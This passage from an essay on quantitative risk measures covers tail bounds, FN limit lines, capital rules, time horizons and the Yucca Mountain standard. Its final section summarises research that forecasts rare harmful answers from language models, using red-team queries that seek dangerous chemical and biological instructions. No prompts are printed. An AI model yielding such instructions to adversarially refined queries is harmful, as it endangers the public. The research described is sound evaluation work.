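| Weights | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard B, 10% less likely |
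|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (expected loss) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Exponential, k = 5 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Exponential, k = 25 | 39 | 50 | 45 |

Both exponential weightings rank Hazard B as worse than Hazard A, and second-order dominance guarantees that no spectral measure will reverse this order. If Hazard B were slightly rarer, the guarantee would no longer hold. A planner with k = 5 would then deal with Hazard A first, while a planner with k = 25 would still start with Hazard B. Acerbi accepts that financial theory offers no natural choice of weights, and treats them as expressing the investor's own attitude.

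Acerbi's conditions do not guarantee sensible results either. Dowd and colleagues also try the weights γ(1 − u)^(γ−1), with γ between 0 and 1. They derive these weights from a common model of risk aversion in which a higher γ means more aversion. The weights meet every condition, but raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the figure for Hazard B from about 26 to about 5, so a more risk-averse planner would report a smaller risk.

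Like ES, these measures can fail to distinguish Hazard B from a one-in-500,000 chance of a million deaths. With k = 25, both score 50, because no quantile's weight exceeds 25, which limits any hazard's score to 25 times its expected loss. The weights depend on a year's rank among other years, not on its number of deaths. Planners who think a million deaths are more than 100 times as bad as 10,000 need a scale of harm like von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

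### Whose attitude to risk?

The discussion so far has assumed one planner with one attitude to risk. The main objection to a single figure is that risk reports usually have many readers, whose attitudes may differ. MacKenzie argues that no single level of risk aversion may suit a whole group, and that any one measure will probably misrepresent some of its members.

MacKenzie's example uses fatal transport accidents in the United States from 2005 to 2009. Commercial airlines had seven, including three that killed 20, 49 and 50 people. Roads had about 180,000, and the worst killed 23. Driving has several times as many expected deaths per million miles as flying. The gap narrows if harm grows faster than the number of deaths, and flying ranks as more dangerous once harm is proportional to deaths raised to a power of about 1.45 or more. MacKenzie thinks a traveller choosing between the two should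 instead compare the probability of a fatal accident, which is roughly 70 times higher per million miles by road. Flying can therefore look far safer than driving or more dangerous, depending on which figure is calculated from the same records.

Research on public attitudes does not settle which power to use. MacKenzie cites studies in which people preferred frequent small accidents to rare large ones with the same expected deaths, but in another experiment people chose to prevent single deaths rather than reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Hazard B is 0.4 times as bad as Hazard A with a power of 0.8, equally bad with a power of 1, and 2.5 times as bad with a power of 1.2. As one remedy, MacKenzie suggests publishing a separate figure for each of several attitudes and letting readers use the one closest to their own.

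But MacKenzie also points out that reporting several numbers does not settle how to rank the risks. Suppose yearly deaths have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 14 for Hazard A, and a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 134 for the slightly rarer version of Hazard B. Somebody still has to decide whether the lower mean makes up for the wider spread. MacKenzie offers a formula for this, which adds c times the standard deviation to the mean. Hazard B is then worse whenever c is above about 0.002. But this produces a single number again, and using one value of c applies the same attitude to risk to everybody.

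The alternative is to publish both figures and accept that readers will draw different conclusions. That may suit a public debate, but a regulator has to treat two applicants with the same risk alike. Without a fixed rule, two officials could weigh the same figures differently. If the regulator publishes c along with the figures, critics can substitute their own value and see whether the decision changes.

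## What several quantiles establish

A report can list quantiles at several confidence levels instead of one figure. Suppose an analyst reports that the 95%, 99% and 99.9% quantiles of a year's deaths are 10, 100 and 1,000, and that no year could bring more than 100,000 deaths. Any fixed list of this kind narrows the possible loss distributions but does not identify which one is correct.

### Bracketing the tail

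Each quantile gives one point on the exceedance curve. Since the curve never rises, the quantiles on either side of a loss limit the probability of exceeding it. The chance of more than 500 deaths is between 0.1% and 1%, because 500 is between the 99% and 99.9% quantiles. With the 99% quantile alone, the range would be zero to 1%. The chance of more than 5,000 deaths is between zero and 0.1%, and the listed quantiles don't narrow it further.

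The same reasoning limits the 95% ES. It is lowest if each part of the tail has the fewest deaths the quantiles allow, and highest if each part has the most.

| Part of the tail | Share of years | Deaths in a year | Lowest contribution to ES | Highest contribution to ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 99% | 4% | 10 to 100 | 8 | 80 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9% | 100 to 1,000 | 18 | 180 |
| Above 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 to 100,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
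| Total | 5% | | 46 | 2,260 |

So the 95% ES lies between 46 and 2,260 deaths, and the last 0.1% of probability supplies 88% of the upper bound. In general, for confidence levels α₁ < … < αₖ with quantiles q₁, …, qₖ and a maximum loss M, we set αₖ₊₁ = 1 and qₖ₊₁ = M. Then

Σ (αᵢ₊₁ − αᵢ) qᵢ ≤ (1 − α₁) ES(α₁) ≤ Σ (αᵢ₊₁ − αᵢ) qᵢ₊₁, with i running from 1 to k.

Here the upper bound is 260 + M/50. Doubling the maximum M nearly doubles the bound, and without a maximum there is no upper bound.

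How much a fourth quantile narrows the range depends on where it falls. A 97% quantile of 30 deaths would narrow the range only to between 54 and 2,232. A 99.99% quantile of 10,000 deaths would narrow it to between 64 and 640, but it describes a one-in-10,000-year loss, for which there is far less evidence.

An analyst can also narrow the range by assuming a shape for the distribution. Joining the three points with straight lines on logarithmic scales, and extending the last line to 100,000 deaths, gives an ES of about 180. More than half of that comes from the part of the line beyond 1,000 deaths, for which the quantiles provide no evidence.

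For Hazard B, all three quantiles are zero. If the report also gives the maximum of 10,000 deaths, a reader can conclude only that the 95% ES, whose true value is 40, is between 0 and 200.

### The case for five measures

Guégan and Tarrant want banks to report enough risk measures for a regulator to work out the shape of the tail. They start with three: the 95% VaR, the 95% ES and the maximum loss, which is the largest loss with a probability above zero. They then draw different tails that have more and more of these figures in common.

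Very different tails can share the same value of a single risk measure. Guégan and Tarrant draw three tails that all have a 95% VaR of zero but maximum losses of 5, 10 and 20. Tails can differ just as much when only the ES or only the maximum loss is fixed.

Tails can also match on any two of the measures and differ on the third. The tails described earlier, with a VaR of 0 and an ES of 10, have maximum losses of 15, 20 and 30. Tails with a VaR of 0 and a maximum loss of 5 can have an ES of 1.7, 2.5 or 3.3. Tails with an ES of 5 and a maximum loss of 15 can have a VaR of 0, −5 or −15, where a negative VaR is a gain.

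Guégan and Tarrant draw four tails that all have a value at risk (VaR) of 0, an expected shortfall (ES) of 5 and a maximum of 10. One is evenly spread, and the others rise and fall. They argue that a bank lending in several neighbourhoods might have a tail that rises and falls if foreclosures spread through one neighbourhood while most owners in another have plenty of home equity. They cannot justify the last tail, a row of identical peaks, but it shows that infinitely many tails share these three values, because the peaks can always be made narrower and more numerous.

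After adding the 99% VaR and 99% ES, for a total of five measures, they still find three tails that share every figure, and they concede that infinitely many more exist. But two of the three barely differ, and only the even spread seems likely to occur naturally. They conclude that five measures should distinguish loss distributions "in almost all natural circumstances", and recommend that banks report all five to regulators, with the maximum loss included where possible.

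The examples look contrived partly because Guégan and Tarrant mistakenly state that any tail with the same start, end and ES as an even spread must be symmetric. It only needs the same average. Suppose a tail runs from 0 to 10, with 60% of its probability spread evenly between 0 and 5 and 40% spread evenly between 7.5 and 10. Its average is 5, the same as for an even spread from 0 to 10, but it is not symmetric, and losses above 7.5 are 1.6 times as likely as under the even spread.

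Catastrophe distributions that share all five measures can look ordinary. The table shows, for two regions, the expected number of years with each death toll in 100,000 years.

| Deaths in a year | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| 100 | 700 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 280 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 5 |

In both regions, larger disasters are rarer. Both have a 95% and 99% VaR of zero, a 95% ES of 200, a 99% ES of 1,000 and a maximum of 100,000. Yet a year with at least 10,000 deaths is three times as likely in the North, and a year with 100,000 deaths is five times as likely in the South. Also reporting the 99.9% VaR and ES would not distinguish the regions, because both have a VaR of 1,000 and an ES of 7,300 at that level.

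The claim is more plausible for a bank whose maximum loss is only a few times its 99% VaR, because losses beyond the VaR then fall within a fairly narrow range. The maximum is also the hardest of the five figures to trust. Guégan and Tarrant allow it to come from historical records, which may not contain the worst possible loss, or from a model, where it may simply reflect an assumption.

The five figures put an upper limit on the probability of disaster, though they don't identify it. A 99% ES of 1,000 means that the worst 1,000 years in 100,000 have a million deaths in total. At most ten of those years can have 100,000 or more deaths, so the probability of such a year is at most 0.01%. A 99% quantile would have allowed a probability of up to 1%.

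### Limit lines

A regulator can turn several quantiles into a criterion by setting a limit for each. Doing this for every confidence level produces a limit line on an FN curve. The usual line has the form

F(n) ≤ C/nˢ for every n,

where F(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths, C sets the height of the line and s its steepness. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calls a line risk neutral if s = 1, as in the limit that HSE staff used for chemical sites. With s = 2, an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

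The Dutch line for industrial sites has C = 0.001 and s = 2. Accidents with ten or more deaths may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents with a hundred or more at most once in 10 million. The 99.999% quantile of yearly deaths must therefore be below 10, and the 99.99999% quantile below 100. According to TU Delft, officials use the line as a reference point and have to justify accepting a site's risk whether it is above or below the line.

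In 1997, two statisticians of transport safety attacked the whole approach. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that limit lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and inconsistent ones. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out the argument step by step. It begins by dividing the frequency of n or more deaths by the limit for n, and taking the largest ratio:

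v = the maximum over n of F(n)/C(n), where C(n) is the limit for n deaths.

A site meets the criterion if v is at most 1. The line sets a limit for every possible death toll, but it still reduces each site to one number, the worst ratio, and discards everything else.

This is how the unreasonable conclusions arise. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, compares sites that just meet a line with C = 0.01 and s = 1. A site with only one possible accident has an expected loss of 0.01 deaths a year, wherever on the line that accident falls. A site whose curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths has an expected loss of about 0.075, which is 7.5 times as high. (This corresponds to a maximum of about 1,000 deaths, since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 is about 7.5.)

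The gap can be even larger. Hazards A and B both just meet the line 2/n, and each has an expected loss of 2 deaths a year. The hazard with a yearly probability 2/x of killing more than x people also just meets the line, but its expected loss is about 38 deaths a year, even with deaths capped at the world's population.

The charge of inconsistency concerns how a regulator judges two sites together. Evans and Verlander require that if both sites are just tolerable separately, the pair must be just tolerable too, and that if both are intolerable, the pair must be intolerable too. The limit for the pair has to be the sum of the two separate limits.

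Suppose the limit for each site is 1/n accidents a year with n or more deaths. The first site has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, and the second has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. Both have v = 1, so both are just tolerable. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, against a combined limit of 2/10, or 0.2, which gives a ratio of 0.55. For 100 or more deaths, the ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.02, or 0.5. The pair has v = 0.55, the larger of the two ratios, and is well within the combined limit.

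If accidents become 50% more frequent at both sites, each site has v = 1.5 and fails. Assessed together, the two sites have v = 0.825 and pass, so a company could get two intolerable plants approved by submitting them as one.

Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected harm, which avoids the inconsistency because the figures for separate sites simply add up.

Their requirement is demanding, and the 99% ES fails it too. The 99% ES is 100 deaths for Hazard A and 200 for Hazard B, but 298 for a region facing both (assuming they never strike in the same year), so two hazards slightly over their separate limits could pass if assessed together. In finance, a combined figure below the sum of its parts is normally welcome, because an insurer can use the same capital for storms and earthquakes, whose worst years rarely coincide. For deaths, Evans and Verlander have the better argument, because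 a quiet year at one chemical plant does not help the people living near another, and it is hard to see why approval should depend on whether the two plants apply together.

Making the line steeper creates a different problem because, as Høj shows, the slope corresponds to a power in the scale of harm. With s = 2, an accident with ten times the deaths counts as a hundred times as bad. If one death counts as 7 million Swiss francs, an accident with 1,000 deaths counts as 7 trillion francs. With s = 3, it counts as 7,000 trillion, more than 70 times the world's yearly output. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents explicitly instead of leaving them implicit in the slope.

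### Limits that produce a capital figure

Two later proposals from financial mathematics also set several limits at once, but express the result as the amount of capital a company needs. Bignozzi, Burzoni and Munari (2018), in *Risk measures based on benchmark loss distributions*, start from what amounts to a limit line for money: a maximum acceptable probability for losses above each size. The company must hold enough capital for its uncovered losses to stay within the limits. If the regulator allows uncovered losses of u₁, …, uₖ at confidence levels α₁, …, αₖ, the required capital is

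the maximum over i of VaR(αᵢ) − uᵢ.

Suppose the quantiles of 10, 100 and 1,000 are in millions of dollars, and the regulator allows uncovered losses of 0, 50 and 500. The three differences are 10, 50 and 500, so the company needs $500 million, and the 99.9% limit determines the answer. Evans and Verlander's v measures how far the limit line would have to move up for a site to pass, whereas this figure measures how far the company's losses would have to move down. (*Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance* (2024) places this measure in one family with VaR and with "Λ-quantiles", which replace the fixed confidence level with one that depends on the size of the loss.)

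Bignozzi and colleagues prove that a limit on VaR or ES cannot do the same. However strict the limit on the 99% ES, losses above any given size can still have a probability of almost 1%. But their proof relies on enormous gains to offset the large losses, and a death toll can't be negative. If the 99% ES of yearly deaths is at most 200, the probability of x or more deaths is at most 2/x for every x above 200. A limit on ES therefore implies a limit line with a slope of −1. A regulator who wants the largest disasters to be rarer than that needs a further limit.

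The benchmark approach can usefully give a finite capital requirement when ES is infinite. Bignozzi and colleagues consider a loss that occurs with probability 1% and has a Pareto tail of index 1. Its 99.9% VaR is 9. They compare this loss with limit lines that all allow a 0.1% probability of any uncovered loss but fall at different rates as the loss grows. The required capital is 25 if the allowed probability falls roughly with the square root of the loss, 1,055 if it falls with the power 0.75, and infinite if it falls with the power 1. The required capital therefore depends heavily on which line the regulator chooses, and the regulator cannot derive that choice from records of past losses.

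A short list of limits also has an advantage over an endless line. In one example, a company whose losses exactly follow the line needs no capital, but an arbitrarily small change in the distribution makes the requirement infinite. With finitely many limits, all at confidence levels below 100%, small changes in the distribution have small effects on the requirement, provided the distribution has no gaps.

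The drawback is that a company can reduce its requirement by splitting its business into parts, because the measure is not subadditive except when it equals the maximum loss. If the confidence levels stop below 100%, as they do in any practical list of quantiles, the company can do so without limit. Bignozzi and colleagues suggest requiring at least the expected loss as a safeguard.

*Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020) replaces the quantiles with tail averages, called expected shortfall (ES). The required capital becomes the maximum over i of ES(αᵢ) − rᵢ, where rᵢ is the uncovered tail average that the regulator allows at each level, with r₁ = 0. The paper's example compares two normally distributed losses, one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.125, the other with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have a 99% ES of 1.33. If the regulator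 also allows an uncovered average of at most 0.1 in the worst 0.25% of cases, the first still needs capital of 1.33 but the second needs 1.45.

They also tried the method on daily returns of the S&P 500 and NASDAQ share indices from 1999 to June 2020, adding a limit on the 99% ES to the ordinary 95% ES. The adjusted figure was about the same as the ordinary one most of the time, but visibly higher when markets were in trouble: after the dot-com bubble, in the 2008 crisis and in early 2020.

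Adjusted ES never contradicts second-order stochastic dominance, so unlike the 99% VaR, it cannot rank Hazard A as worse than Hazard B. It also answers part of Evans and Verlander's first objection, because each limit applies to an average over the whole tail beyond its confidence level. But adjusted ES still depends only on whichever limit is hardest to meet, and splitting a business can still lower it.

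Suppose a company has a 99% ES of $100 million and a 99.9% ES of $400 million. The regulator requires capital to cover the first figure in full but lets the second exceed capital by up to $200 million. The company therefore needs $200 million, the larger of 100 and 400 − 200. If it splits into two identical halves, each has ES figures of $50 million and $200 million. With the same $200 million allowance, each half needs only $50 million, so together they need $100 million, although the total risk hasn't changed. Burzoni and colleagues prove that such savings are limited, and in this example no amount of splitting can bring the total below the company's 99% ES of $100 million.

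*Risk measures based on target risk profiles* (2024) extends the same idea to other families of risk measures and identifies conditions under which the result is subadditive. The saving in this example arises because each half receives the full allowance. A simpler remedy is for the regulator to divide the allowance too, so that each half needs $100 million and the total returns to $200 million. TU Delft describes a similar rule for sharing a national limit on deaths among hazardous sites, in which doubling the number of sites halves C for each.

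## Why the time horizon changes the answer

The quantiles and limits discussed so far mostly cover a single year. Someone deciding whether to approve a nuclear waste store has to look much further ahead. A longer horizon can reverse the ranking of two hazards even if neither hazard changes.

### From one year to many

The earlier calculation for floods during a 30-year mortgage works for any yearly probability p and any number n of independent years. The chance of at least one event is one minus the chance of n years in a row without one:

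P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Hazard A is 100 times as likely as Hazard B to strike within a year, 76 times as likely within 30 years (45% against 0.6%), and 5.5 times as likely within 1,000 years. The ratio shrinks because Hazard A's probability cannot go above 100%. Adding up the yearly probabilities, a common shortcut, works for Hazard B over 30 years but gives 60% for Hazard A, because it counts a period with two events twice.

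Expected loss is easier to convert. It grows in proportion to the number of years, so both hazards have an expected loss of 60 deaths over 30 years.

A quantile can stay the same as the time horizon lengthens by decades, then jump when it lengthens by one more year. Over 50 years, Hazard B has a 99.005% chance of never striking, so the 99% VaR of its total deaths is zero. Over 51 years, that chance falls below 99%, to 98.985%, and the VaR rises to 10,000. Hazard A's VaR is 400 over either period. A planner who ranks the hazards by VaR will therefore deal with Hazard A first on a 50-year horizon and Hazard B first on a 51-year one.

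The formula also assumes that the analyst knows p. Suppose two models of a hazard are equally plausible, one with a yearly probability of 0.1% and the other with 1.9%. The average is 1%, which compounds to 63% over a century. But the first model gives 9.5% over a century and the second gives 85%, which average to 47%. From the analyst's point of view the years are not independent, because each quiet year makes the lower probability more plausible. The analyst should therefore convert each model's figure to the new horizon before averaging.

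### Two hazards with the same ten-year figure

The yearly probability may also change over time. The hazard rate is the probability of the event in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet, and its path over time is the hazard profile. With yearly probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one event becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Very different hazard profiles can give the same ten-year probability. In the table, the constant hazard is 1% a year, while the rising hazard is 0.1% a year for the first five years and 1.89% a year for the next five.

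| Chance of at least one event | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year | 1% | 0.1% |
| In the first five years | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| In ten years | 9.6% | 9.6% |

If a complete defence against either hazard took five years to build, it would cut the ten-year chance from 9.6% to 4.9% for the constant hazard and to 0.5% for the rising one. It would therefore prevent nearly twice as much risk from the rising hazard, but the ten-year figure alone doesn't show this. Spreading 9.6% evenly over ten years gives about 1% a year for both hazards, which is ten times too high for the rising hazard's first year. Surveys that ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe by a certain date also leave out how the risk is spread over time. Adding the five-year figure distinguishes these two hazards, but doesn't show how the risk is spread within each five-year period.

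### Reading a quantile-by-horizon table

A quantile-by-horizon table has confidence levels along one side and horizons along the other. This one gives the quantiles of total deaths.

| | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A, 95% | 0 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Hazard A, 99% | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 |
| Hazard A, 99.9% | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Hazard B, 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
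| Hazard B, 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Hazard B, 99.9% | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The entry of 300 means that Hazard A has at least a 99% chance of killing no more than 300 people in 30 years. Hazard B's disaster appears by the 10-year column at the 99.9% level and by the 100-year column at the 99% level. At the 95% level, it would appear only with a time horizon of at least 257 years.

If a hazard's figures fall as the confidence level rises or as the time horizon lengthens, they contain an error. They cannot fall over a longer horizon because everyone who dies in the first 10 years also counts among the deaths over 30 years. The horizon check applies only to running totals of irreversible losses, not to an investment that may regain its value or a table of deaths in particular future years.

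A less obvious check compares quantiles at different levels and horizons. If each of ten years has at most a 0.1% chance of more than q deaths, the chance that at least one year exceeds q is at most 1%, whether or not the years are independent. The 99% quantile over ten years is therefore at most ten times the largest 99.9% quantile for a single year. Hazard B's 99.9% quantile is zero in every year, so its 99% quantile over ten years must also be zero.

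Subtracting the entry for a shorter horizon from the entry for a longer one does not generally give the quantile for the remaining years. Hazard A's 99% quantile is 300 over 30 years and 200 over 10 years, but over the remaining 20 years it is 200, not 100. Passing the checks also doesn't prove that a table is accurate, since a table of zeros passes them all.

### The square-root-of-time rule

Banks have far more data on daily losses than on losses over longer periods. Daníelsson and Zigrand (2005), in *On time-scaling of risk and the square–root–of–time rule*, point out that it would take 12 years to collect 300 separate ten-day returns. Banks have therefore tended to estimate VaR for one day and multiply it by the square root of the number of days:

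VaR(n days) = √n × VaR(1 day).

For ten days the multiplier is about 3.2. *A novel scaling approach for unbiased adjustment of risk estimators* (2023) describes this scaling as still the most common way to convert between holding periods.

The square-root-of-time rule works because the variances of independent returns add up. If every day has the same variance, ten days have ten times the variance of one day, and so √10 times the standard deviation. If daily returns are also normal with an average of zero, every quantile is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation and grows at the same rate, so the rule is exact. If the average is not zero, its contribution grows in proportion to the number of days, faster than the standard deviation, so it matters more over longer horizons.

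Daníelsson and Zigrand examine what happens when markets sometimes crash. In one of their examples, a $1,000 portfolio fluctuates as much as the S&P 500 share index and also loses a quarter of its value in a crash about once every 25 years. Over 10 days, the rule gives a 99% VaR of $74, close to the true figure of $76. Over 60 days it gives $181, but the true figure is $258. The chance of a crash is only 0.016% on any one day, so the crash has almost no effect on the one-day quantile. Within 60 trading days the chance is 0.96%, which takes up nearly all of the worst 1% of cases. (Shares have also tended to rise, and over ten days this happens to offset the error from ignoring crashes.)

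Hazard B is an extreme case of the same problem. Its 99% VaR over one year is zero, so the square-root rule gives zero for every longer horizon too.

With a Pareto tail, a very large total loss over n days usually comes from one very bad day. The chance of a total above x is therefore roughly n times the chance for a single day, or n(m/x)^β, where β is the tail index, so VaR grows by a factor of n^(1/β). Over ten days that factor is 10 when β is 1, about 3.2 when β is 2, and 1.8 when β is 4. The square-root rule is right only when β is 2, and it understates risk for heavier tails (lower β) and overstates it for lighter ones.

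In *Scaling conditional tail probability and quantile estimators*, Cotter (2009) finds a tail index above 2 for the S&P 500 and argues that the square-root rule overstates its risk over longer periods. This is compatible with Daníelsson and Zigrand's result, because the crashes they consider are too rare to show up in the daily quantile. But Cotter wrongly applies the factor n^(1/β) to probabilities as well as to quantiles, so the estimated chance of losing more than 5% rises from 0.68% in a day to only 1.04% in a week of five trading days. The approximation behind the method multiplies probabilities by n, which would give about 3.4%.

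### Rankings that reverse overnight

Rankings can also change when new information arrives. Klüppelberg and Zhang (2015), in *Time-consistency of risk measures with GARCH volatilities and their estimation*, write ρₜ(X) for the risk figure that an analyst would calculate for a loss X at time t, using everything known by then. The measure is time-consistent if

ρₜ₊₁(X) ≥ ρₜ₊₁(Y) in every possible situation implies ρₜ(X) ≥ ρₜ(Y).

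In other words, if X is sure to look at least as risky as Y tomorrow, it should look at least as risky today.

VaR does not have this property. Suppose there is a 0.9% chance that tomorrow's forecast will show a hurricane heading for two towns. The hurricane would kill 1,000 people in East and 900 in West. If there is no hurricane, a polluted well would kill 10 people in East, and West would have a 0.9% chance of an explosion that kills 900.

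| 99% VaR of deaths | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 900 |
| Tomorrow, if a hurricane is coming | 1,000 | 900 |
| Tomorrow, if no hurricane is coming | 10 | 0 |

West looks much worse today because it has a 1.8% chance of 900 deaths, while East's 0.9% chance of 1,000 deaths lies just beyond the quantile. Yet East will look worse tomorrow whatever the forecast shows. A planner who relies on VaR would send help to West today, knowing that VaR will favour East tomorrow. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian note in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) that critics regard such reversals as "a staple of irrational behavior".

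Cheridito and Stadje (2009), in *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives*, propose working backwards. The analyst first calculates tomorrow's VaR in each situation, then treats those figures as the possible losses and calculates their VaR today. This makes VaR time-consistent. Here it gives 10 for East and zero for West, so the ranking no longer changes. However, today's figure for West leaves out its 1.8% chance of 900 deaths.

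Managers who talked to Iancu and colleagues had the opposite worry, that taking extreme quantiles of extreme quantiles would be "overly conservative". Iancu and colleagues argue that repeating a measure in this way can give a higher or lower figure than a single calculation. In the case of the two towns, the figure is lower.

Tail averages can be inconsistent too. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether a region faces a 0.2% chance of 10,000 deaths or the certainty of 2,000 deaths. The 99% ES will be 2,000 after either result, but today it is 2,800, because the worst 1% of cases includes both the 10,000-death disaster and some of the 2,000-death outcomes. A regulator with a limit of 2,500 would therefore reject the risk today, even though it is certain to be within the limit tomorrow. *An Algorithm for Sequential Tail Value at Risk* (Roorda, 2009) uses a modified tail average that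 always stays within the range of its possible later values.

VaR does better on this weaker test. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) confirms that if VaR is certain to be within a limit tomorrow, it is within that limit today. So VaR's inconsistency does more harm when planners rank hazards than when regulators apply a single limit.

Full time consistency is rare. Klüppelberg and Zhang report that among measures that depend only on the loss distribution, just one family has it, the entropic risk measures:

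ρ(L) = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θL)], with θ > 0.

Expected loss is the limiting case as θ approaches zero. With a larger θ, each additional death counts for more than the one before, so these measures do not satisfy homogeneity, one of the four coherence properties.

This matters when an organisation recalculates the figures every year and moves its money in response, but it matters little to someone who reads a risk report once.

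### Growth-at-risk

Economists have used several horizons to forecast recessions. *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk* (Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues, 2018) covers 11 advanced economies, mostly from 1973 to 2017. It estimates growth-at-risk, the growth rate that an economy has only a 5% chance of falling below, for every horizon from one to twelve quarters. With losses counted as positive, growth-at-risk is a 95% VaR.

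Adrian and colleagues used quantile regression. An ordinary regression fits a line through the average outcome, while a quantile regression weights errors on one side of the line more heavily. For the 5th percentile, an outcome below the line counts 19 times as much as an equally distant outcome above it, which pushes the line down until only about 5% of outcomes are below it. They ran a separate regression for each horizon, predicting growth from current growth, inflation, credit growth and an index of financial conditions, which combines up to 17 market indicators such as interest-rate spreads and share-price volatility.

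They found that an economy with easy financial conditions, meaning unusually cheap borrowing and calm markets, is safer than one with average conditions over the next few quarters but more dangerous over two or three years. Under easy conditions, growth-at-risk is about 0.5% in the near term, so even a bad outcome would probably involve some growth, but it falls below −2% over the medium term. Under average conditions, it starts at −2.5% and improves moderately. The reversal is stronger when credit is also growing fast. It barely shows in expected growth, which easy conditions raise by about half a percentage point at first and not at all later.

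Adrian and colleagues suggest this happens because calm markets encourage banks and investors to take more risk, which leaves the economy vulnerable to a shock. In the published version, Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues (2022) present evidence that easy financial conditions cause the later risk.

The medium-term estimates rest on fewer independent cases than there are quarters in the data. Forty-five years contain only 15 separate three-year periods, and financial crises often strike several countries at once. When Adrian and colleagues removed the 2008 crisis from the data, the reversal weakened but remained.

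These figures are average yearly growth rates, so they do not have to pass the checks for cumulative losses. An economy that shrinks at a rate of 2.5% a year for one quarter loses about 0.6% of its output. One that shrinks at 2% a year for three years loses about 6%, roughly ten times as much, even though its yearly rate is better.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses growth-at-risk in its regular financial stability reports. In October 2025, the IMF (2025) judged on this basis that risks to global financial stability were still elevated. According to Ahram Online's *IMF warns of elevated financial stability risks amid asset overvaluation, rising debt*, the forecast gave a 5% chance that global growth would be below 0.5% a year later. The IMF (2026) still described the risks as elevated the following April.

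### A million years at Yucca Mountain

The choice of time horizon for nuclear waste led to a court case. The United States planned to bury its spent nuclear fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the radiation dose that a person living nearby could receive from the repository to 15 millirem a year. Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The limit covered the first 10,000 years.

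Metal containers and dry rock were supposed to hold the waste for a very long time, so the risk would rise over time. A National Academy of Sciences panel had concluded in 1995 that the greatest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial. It found no scientific basis for ending the assessment at 10,000 years, and thought most of the assessment was feasible for about a million years, the period over which the geology should stay stable. A repository could have met the EPA's limit simply because its containers were still intact after 10,000 years.

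Congress had told the EPA in 1992 to set a standard consistent with the Academy's advice. In July 2004, in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA*, a federal appeals court struck down the standard's 10,000-year cut-off because it was not consistent with that advice. The court based its decision on what Congress had written and did not rule that a million years was the right horizon in general.

The EPA's final standard of 2008 keeps the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and allows 100 millirem a year from then until a million years. The agency had earlier proposed a limit of 350 millirem a year for the later period, to be compared with the median of the projected doses. The final rule uses the mean for both periods, which is stricter when a few simulations produce very high doses, because these raise the mean and leave the median almost unchanged.

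A single limit for the whole million years would have had to be either looser for the near future or stricter for the distant one. The EPA avoided this by using two limits, but doing so made a value judgement explicit, because the standard allows people in the distant future nearly seven times the dose it allows earlier generations. Doses in the distant future are harder to predict, but that alone does not show that higher doses are more acceptable.

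### Horizons counted in queries

For an AI model, the number of queries is often a better measure of exposure than the number of years. A rare failure has a billion chances to occur in a billion queries, whether they take a day or a year. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a dangerous answer to each query. A test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer, but a million user queries have a 63% chance.

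In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests. Some queries are much more likely than others to produce a bad answer, so they estimate a separate probability for each query. They can do this even when the test produces no bad answers, by sampling many answers to the same query or calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text. The hazard-profile formula, with queries in place of years, then gives the chance of at least one bad answer in n queries.

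A longer horizon calls for a higher quantile. The most dangerous of 1,000 queries is roughly at the 99.9% quantile of these probabilities, and the most dangerous of 100,000 is roughly at the 99.999% quantile. To estimate quantiles too high for the test to measure directly, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

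They tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using queries meant to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest success probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

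These experiments extended the horizon by a factor of at most 1,000, while widely used models answer billions of queries. The test queries came from the same source as the later ones, but real attackers learn which queries work, so the hazard rate per query may rise over time. A forecast from early queries would then be too low.

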